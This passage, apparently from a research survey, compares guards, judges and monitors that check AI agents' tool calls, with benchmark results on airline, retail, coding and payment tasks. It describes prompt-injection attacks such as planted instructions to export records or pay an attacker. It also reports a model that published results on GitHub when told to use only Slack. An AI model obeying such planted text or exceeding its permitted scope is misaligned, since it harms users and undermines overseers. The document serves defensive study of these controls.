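Reddy and colleagues counted each blocked call as correctly blocked if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided it. The audit included a fifth guard, for basic economy fares, which they left out of the final set. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed the row's guard from the set of five.

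| Guard | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancellation_eligibility` | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| `must_read_before_write` | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| `baggage_allowance` | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| `basic_economy` | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| `passenger_count` | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage guard was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Because it is deterministic, the agent can't get past a wrong refusal by repeating the call. Suppose the guard's code mistakenly allowed only one free bag to customers who are entitled to two. It would then refuse every correct request for a second free bag, whereas a learned judge with a similar error rate might allow some of them.

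Removing any guard except the one for cancellations raised the success rate, even though all nine of the passenger guard's blocks were correct. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the main results, so they don't establish that the passenger guard did harm. But they show why an operator can't judge a guard by its precision alone, since the agent may still fail the task after a correct block prevents a violation.

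The comparison with a reference solution is also limited, because the policy may permit calls that the reference solution doesn't use. The cancellation guard's perfect record therefore means only that it never blocked a cancellation the task required.

### Where there is little to rescue

The guards did not help in two other settings. One was τ²-bench retail, where the tools already enforce many of the shop's rules and return an error when the agent breaks one. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without guards and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a guard reject corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

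The other setting was BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with a guard that checks whether the requested function exists. The guard never fired in 200 conversations. Bad calls in BFCL mostly return errors anyway, and the agent's usual mistakes were making calls in the wrong order or leaving the system in the wrong state.

Sankar and colleagues tested their guard with five Qwen models on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Success fell slightly, from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when the guard returned only a notice that the call had not run. The unguarded agents had done little silent damage for the guard to prevent. A replay showed at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed the records, in only 28 of 1,390 runs. In the airline study, by comparison, the guards stopped at least one call in 83 of gpt-4o-mini's 250 runs.

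Task success can fall much further if the guard withholds permissions that the task needs. Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks on agents with a guard that let the agent read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%. Most of the loss therefore comes from forbidding changes, and a policy that allowed the necessary ones should reduce task success much less.

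Results also vary between agents on the same tasks. *Think Before You Act* reports the share of airline tasks that each agent solved in all three of its runs. With the paper's combined guard, this share rose for four of six agents and fell for two. The guard rarely intervened with the stronger agents. For Qwen3.8-27B, it sent back only about three proposals per hundred runs, so it had little chance to help or harm.

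### Sending the agent back to its task

A refusal can throw away useful work when only part of the agent's plan is unsafe. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a bank statement, and a planted instruction in the statement tells the agent to export customer records. The agent should ignore the instruction and still write the summary. A guard that ends the run prevents the export but also leaves the user without a summary.

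Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, a preprint, present a system called TRIAD for such cases. Its learned judge, Tri-Guard, reads the agent's plan and proposed call before the call runs, then chooses one of three responses:

- "Proceed" lets the call run.
- "Update" returns written feedback and has the agent make a new plan.
- "Refuse" tells the agent to decline the whole request.

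For the bank statement, Tri-Guard should return "update" with feedback for the agent. The feedback restates what the user asked for, explains how the planted text misled the agent, and suggests a safer action if there is one. Tri-Guard then checks the new plan. After three unsuccessful revisions, TRIAD ends the run without executing the call. This rarely happened in the tests, where about 93% of requests for an update needed only one revision.

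To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 tasks and had agents attempt them. They labelled a run "update" if the agent had followed a planted instruction during a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the user's own request was harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback for each run, and the researchers discarded its answer when its decision did not match the label. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining answers.

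In tests on ASB with four agents, TRIAD reduced successful attacks from 74% to 10% of cases on average and raised completion of the original task from 28% to 69%. The attacks were placed either in a tool's output or in the user's request. The next table compares different judges in the same system, with Qwen3-32B as the agent and attacks arriving through tool outputs.

| Judge | Attack succeeds | Agent completes the user's task | Agent refuses |
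|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| TS-Guard | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Tri-Guard | 6% | 62% | 14% |

TS-Guard stopped slightly more attacks than Tri-Guard, but the agent then abandoned almost every task. Existing judges such as TS-Guard were at a disadvantage because the system's message left the agent to decide whether to refuse or revise, while Tri-Guard's message told it which to do. Training also made a large difference, since the untrained Qwen model stopped attacks about as well as Tri-Guard, but the agent usually gave up.

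The attacks also made the gain in completed tasks unusually large. An agent that followed the planted instructions to use only the attacker's tool could hardly finish the user's task. GPT-5.1 resisted most attacks in tool outputs without TRIAD, which raised its completion rate in that test only from 70% to 73%.

On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, which contain no attack, TRIAD lowered the average score across the four agents from about 87 to 76 out of 100 and raised refusals from under 2% to about 16%. If these scores are comparable with the completion rates on ASB, TRIAD would increase the total work done only if attacks affected more than roughly a fifth of all tasks. This estimate is very rough, and Tri-Guard caused almost no loss on ASB's own tasks without attacks.

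The checks take time as well. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step took 7.0 seconds instead of 1.9, including any replanning.

### Holding an edit until the agent has read enough

A coding agent can make a bad change without breaking any policy. For example, it might edit a function after reading only that function, and break code that calls it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a guard called ECLoop that holds back such edits until the agent has looked at the relevant code.

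At the start of a task, a language model reads the bug report and the structure of the repository, then writes conditions such as "inspect the callers of a function before editing it". When the agent proposes an edit to `parse_date`, for example, ECLoop uses a map of which functions call which to find the callers of `parse_date`. It then searches the log of the agent's commands for evidence that the agent has viewed those callers. This check runs as code, so the agent can't pass it by claiming to have read them.

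If evidence is missing, ECLoop holds the edit and lists what the agent still needs to inspect. The agent can read files, search and run diagnostic commands freely in the meantime. ECLoop also lists all missing evidence while the agent works, so a careful agent may never trigger a hold. It applies the same kind of check when the agent tries to submit its patch.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real bugs and hidden tests check the result. They used two models, each with two programs for running the agent.

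| Model and agent program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens with ECLoop, even counting the call that writes the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agents spending less effort on unproductive changes. Having the model review and revise its own finished patch slightly lowered the success rate, which suggests that the timing of the check matters.

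After three holds on the same target, ECLoop releases the action and records the missing evidence. According to Xu and colleagues, the few losses with mini-swe-agent came from agents that kept proposing the same action until ECLoop released it. The guard in *Think Before You Act* similarly lets the next proposal through unchecked after two revisions of a database change.

Releasing the action keeps a mistaken guard from trapping the agent forever. This is sensible for an edit that a programmer can still review and undo. But it would let an agent exceed the daily cap on Dana's transfers by asking often enough, so a payments guard should keep refusing and pass the case to a person.

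### Separating the block from the message

When a guard blocks a call and explains why, the agent could do better because of the block, the explanation, or the chance to think again. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their airline results don't separate these effects, because their guards always returned a reason.

Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining a block helps the agent. Some agents were told only that the call had not run, while others were also told which rule it broke and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With this extra information, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of blocked actions that an agent later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but this difference could be chance.

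Part of the uncertainty comes from comparing separate runs. The largest model solved 71.2% of tasks with hints and 75.9% without. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only without hints, the agent in the run with hints never received a refusal, so the hints can't have caused those failures.

ECLoop offers some evidence that holding back edits helps more than advice alone. On 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the full system solved 68. It solved 63 without the running list of missing evidence, and 58 when it kept the list but no longer held back edits. With so few tasks, a difference of five may be chance.

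Any interruption may be enough to help some agents. In tests in *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 improved only with the real guard, but gpt-oss-120b improved as much when every database change was sent back once, right or wrong, as it did with the guard. gpt-oss-120b apparently benefited more from a second attempt than from the guard's checks.

The value of a specific message also depends on what went wrong. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a preprint, compared different wordings of tool error messages across five models. When an agent lacked permission, a message that named the login tool led to recovery in 53% of cases, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue." When the agent had used a wrong unit or left out a field, the wording made almost no difference. Bad advice reduced recovery, and removing the terminal command from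 messages that recommended one raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points on average.

The most specific message would be a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues searched for such corrections after the runs had finished. For 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, they found a corrected call that the policy allowed. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agent later made the corrected call by itself in 22 of the 88 cases, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't prove that supplying the correction would help, because agents may find it by themselves mainly in easier tasks.

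To measure each effect, researchers could give the same agent several kinds of response:

| Condition | What happens to the call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | It runs | The tool's result |
| Warning | It runs if the agent proposes it again | The broken rule |
| Bare refusal | It does not run | A fixed notice |
| Refusal with a reason | It does not run | The broken rule |
| Refusal with guidance | It does not run | The broken rule and a permitted next step |
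| Random refusal | Calls chosen at random do not run | A fixed notice |

Comparing a bare refusal with no guard would show the effect of the block. Comparing it with a refusal that gives a reason would show what the explanation adds. Comparing that explained refusal with a warning that gives the same reason but lets the agent make the call anyway would show whether enforcement is necessary. Refusing calls at random, as often as the guard does, would test whether it matters which calls the guard stops. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a preprint on tools that fail silently, uses a similar control for the message. It keeps the detector and the timing of its warnings but replaces each specific finding with the same general caution.

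The researchers should save the state of the run at the first block and continue from there several times under each condition. The agents would then all face the same refusal, which avoids the problem with the 35 tasks above. Random refusals would need separate runs, because they stop different calls. The test should also count violations separately from completed tasks, so that an agent can't score well by giving the customer a refund the policy forbids.

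## Which actions reach the guard, and how deployed systems combine checks

A guard can only check the actions that pass through it. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, a preprint on agents that manage cloud servers, He and Yu (2026) prove that their guard enforces its policy if every change to the servers goes through it. Whether every change does so in a real system depends largely on where the operator installs the guard.

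### Four places to install a guard

A guard intercepts actions at its enforcement point, and operators have four main choices for where to put it. The first is a gateway, a separate service that inspects requests as they pass from the host program to the tool servers. The second is the host program's own permission system, if it has one, which decides whether the program may run a tool. The third is a policy engine added inside the host program, as in AgentSpec and Progent. The fourth is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files or start other programs.

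*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a preprint, compares what a guard can read at each point when an agent asks to read the file `/data/r.txt`.

| Enforcement point | What the guard can read |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The tool name `read_file`, the path, and the headers of the network message |
| Host program's permission system | The tool name, the path, and the current point in the session |
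| Policy engine inside the host program | The path, as a typed argument |
| Kernel | A system event, `openat`, with the path, the process that caused it and that process's parent |

A gateway can apply a rule about `read_file` but has no information about earlier events in the session unless it receives that separately. A guard in the kernel can identify the process that opened the file, but not the tool call that led to it or the user's request. It also receives events from programs unrelated to the agent, and it has to run on the same machine as the agent.

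The third row is probably too strict, because Toyoda and colleagues place Progent at this point and Progent's rules use tool names. They also contradict themselves about permission systems, writing that permission modes can't inspect a tool's arguments but listing the arguments as readable in their table. What a guard can read therefore depends on both the product and the guard's position.

To measure coverage, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under different guards, without a model, so that every run was identical. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine. They compared this record with each guard's log to see which actions the guard had checked, which had gone ahead unchecked, and which something else, such as a network filter, had stopped.

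Each guard checked only the actions that crossed its enforcement point. Monitoring in the kernel can observe the most actions but gives the least information about the agent's purpose, while checks at the other positions have more context but cover fewer actions. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining guards at different layers, for example a permission system in the host program with monitoring in the kernel. An operator can also block network connections that the agent doesn't need, so no guard has to check them.

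Toyoda and colleagues replayed actions on only 4 of the 15 routes they identified, so most of their coverage claims rest on analysing the designs. The kernel guard they tested also checked less than a guard in that position could. They count an action as checked if it reaches the guard, even though the guard may still make the wrong decision.

### A rule in a policy language

Companies already use policy languages to control access to ordinary software. Two of them, Rego and Cedar, also work in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of components for controlling agents. Microsoft gives this example of a Rego rule in its documentation:

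```
package agentgovernance

default allow = false

allow {
    input.tool_name == "file_read"
}
```

The `default` line blocks every call unless a rule allows it. The lines in braces allow a call if its tool name is `file_read`. Suppose the agent proposes these two calls:

```
file_read(path="/data/r.txt")      allow = true
file_write(path="/etc/config")     allow = false
```

The first call meets the condition and goes ahead. The second doesn't, so `allow` keeps its default value and the toolkit blocks the call. AgentSpec would allow a call that no rule covers. The example rule doesn't check the path, so it would also let the agent read a file of salaries. A programmer would prevent that by adding a condition on the path inside the braces.

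Such rules run quickly. By Microsoft's own figure, the toolkit's policy engine takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

A newer part of the toolkit, the Agent Control Specification, defines when an agent's host program should consult the rules. Microsoft lists eight moments, including before and after each model or tool call and just before the final reply. The host sends a description of the situation, and the rule returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. A company's security team can use the same rule file for agents written in different programming languages. However, the checks run only at points that the agent's software already exposes, so they can't cover actions that never pass through those points.

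The specification also keeps no record between checks. To apply the daily cap on Dana's transfers, the host would have to supply the $450 already paid with each new request. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit does not connect individually permitted actions that add up to a harmful sequence.

Cloud companies offer similar controls in their services. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Microsoft Foundry applies guardrails when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds, while Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy. They classify Claude Code's permission modes as a control in the host program and note that an operator can add a gateway in front of the tool servers.

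### When two rules disagree

A large organisation may have rules from several departments, and two of them can give different answers for the same call. Suppose a company-wide rule with priority 100 forbids agents to make payments, while a rule for the payments assistant, with priority 10, allows them. Microsoft's toolkit offers four ways to settle this:

| Setting | How it decides | Result for the payment |
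|---|---|---|
| `DenyOverrides` | Any refusal wins | Blocked |
| `AllowOverrides` | Any permission wins | Allowed |
| `PriorityFirstMatch` | The rule with the highest priority wins | Blocked |
| `MostSpecificWins` | A rule for one agent beats a rule for the whole organisation | Allowed |

The same two rules can therefore stop every payment or allow them all, depending on one setting. Letting refusals override approvals is safer for a payments assistant, but the company-wide rule then needs an exception before the assistant can do its job. An auditor needs to know this setting as well as the rules to tell what the guard will do.

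A rule and a judge can also disagree. The Agent Control Specification handles this by running the judge first and giving its result to the rule as evidence. The rule then determines how that result is used, so it can block an over-limit transfer even if the judge does not flag it. The drawback is that the operator pays for a model call even when the rule alone could have settled the matter.

### From rules to a judge to a person

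Supporters of combined guards would use rules for clear cases, a judge for cases that need interpretation, and a person for those that are high-stakes or still uncertain. Claude Code's auto mode combines rules and a judge, as did Microsoft's demonstration agent for bank customers. A Rego rule checked whether the agent had authorization before it opened client records or prepared a trade. Microsoft used a model to recognise coercive requests, because the structured data wasn't enough to distinguish them reliably from legitimate ones.

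No single threshold correctly classified all four emails to the courier about Mr Hale, but a person could decide the uncertain cases. The guard could block emails that score above 0.7, allow those below 0.3, and refer the rest to the user. It would then block the email about his new leg (0.90), allow the one about the doorbell (0.02), and refer the other two (0.45 and 0.40).

This gets all four right only if the user answers both questions correctly. People often don't read approval requests carefully, as Anthropic found when most of its testers approved a dangerous command. A guard that asks the user about half of all emails would soon have the same problem, so the first two stages need to decide nearly every case.

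### What ToolFence gains from a second stage

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, a preprint, measured what happens when a judge reviews only the calls that the rules don't cover. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one names a tool, the values or sources allowed for its sensitive arguments, and how many times the agent may use it. Code then checks every proposed call:

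```
allow if  the task has reached the right stage
     and  the tool and its effect match a permission
     and  the sensitive arguments match
     and  the permission has uses left
```

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The code allows that payment once. It rejects a payment of $100 to Mallory because the recipient is wrong, and a second payment to BillPay because the permission covered only one payment.

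The first list may omit a step the task needs, such as searching a drive for the file the user wants to send. When the agent proposes that step, ToolFence passes the call to a separate judge. If the judge approves it, ToolFence adds a permission for that exact call, and the agent has to propose it again so the code can check it. Progent also requires approval to add permissions, but every request was granted in its tests, whereas ToolFence's judge can refuse.

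Li and colleagues compared versions of the system on ASB, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent.

| Guard | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Rules only | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| Rules, then judge | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |

Adding the judge to the rules raised task completion by 8.5 points and barely changed the attack rate. This is the clearest measured benefit of combining the two. The combination also did slightly better on both attacks and tasks than a judge on every call, but these differences could be chance if the percentages come from the benchmark's 800 cases. The time saving is easier to trust because the combined guard made about a third as many judge calls.

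The table covers one agent and one benchmark, and the developers ran the test themselves. A language model wrote the permissions, so the "rules only" row doesn't show how well rules written by people would perform.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the code 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. It let through 5 of the unauthorised calls and rejected none of the legitimate ones. However, Li and colleagues had constructed 226 of the unauthorised calls to use a permission at the wrong stage or after its uses had run out, and ToolFence has a check for each kind. All five misses came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so a check on where the number came from could not detect the fraud.

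Other evidence for combining checks is weaker. In *Think Before You Act*, the judge's questions added little to the compiled code on the airline tasks. On telephone-support tasks, the complete guard helped all eight agents, raising the share of tasks they solved in all three runs by an average of 16.9 points. But there was no gain when the test was repeated with a different model playing the customer, and neither test compared the complete guard with its separate parts.

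He and Yu require an action to pass both a policy check and a check that it fits the agent's stated reason. In their prototype, the policy check stopped 93% of unsafe proposed actions and the second check caught the remaining 7%. This suggests that a second check can catch what the first one misses. Both checks are deterministic functions, so the result doesn't show the value of a learned judge.

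For the full sequence of rules, judge and person, there are design arguments but no measurements here that compare it with simpler arrangements.

### Watching the whole run

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that unfold over many steps. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, it reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max as the agent and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues found that the judge sometimes approved overly broad permissions because a harmful step seemed necessary for the task.

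An agent can also cause this kind of trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a benchmark's instructions and published them on GitHub, outside its permitted area. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused internal access to the model while it built new safeguards.

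One of these is a monitor that reviews the run so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This check involves a person only after the monitor has found something suspicious.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so the absence of serious incidents since access resumed can't be credited to the monitor alone. OpenAI deliberately made the first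 version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This kind of monitor complements a check on each call. The daily cap should still stop an excessive transfer immediately, because a monitor that detects the pattern later can't recover the money.

### When the guard itself fails

Like Sankar and colleagues' guard, Microsoft's specification fails closed. It blocks the call if the rule, a judge's evidence or the processing of the verdict fails. ToolFence, like Sankar and colleagues' guard, protects against repeating a payment whose outcome is unknown.

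Where a guard runs affects what happens when it crashes. If a gateway stops working, the calls that depend on it fail by default because they can't reach their tools. If a check inside the host program crashes, the program can still run the tool, so its developer has to decide in advance whether it should.

If every call depends on a judge, blocking whenever the judge fails can interrupt many tasks. Suppose the judge fails to answer one request in a thousand, and the failures are independent. A task with 100 calls would then have about a 10% chance of at least one interruption. If rules settled 90 of those calls without the judge, the chance would fall to about 1%. An operator could also vary the response by type of action, for example by letting the agent read public files during an outage but holding payments for a person to approve.

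A guard that never starts is harder to notice than one that crashes, because the agent appears to work normally. The kernel guard that Toyoda and colleagues tested failed to load on two kernel versions, so they began each run with an action that the policy forbids and continued only after the guard had blocked it and the block appeared in the log. An operator can do the same before giving an agent access to real accounts.
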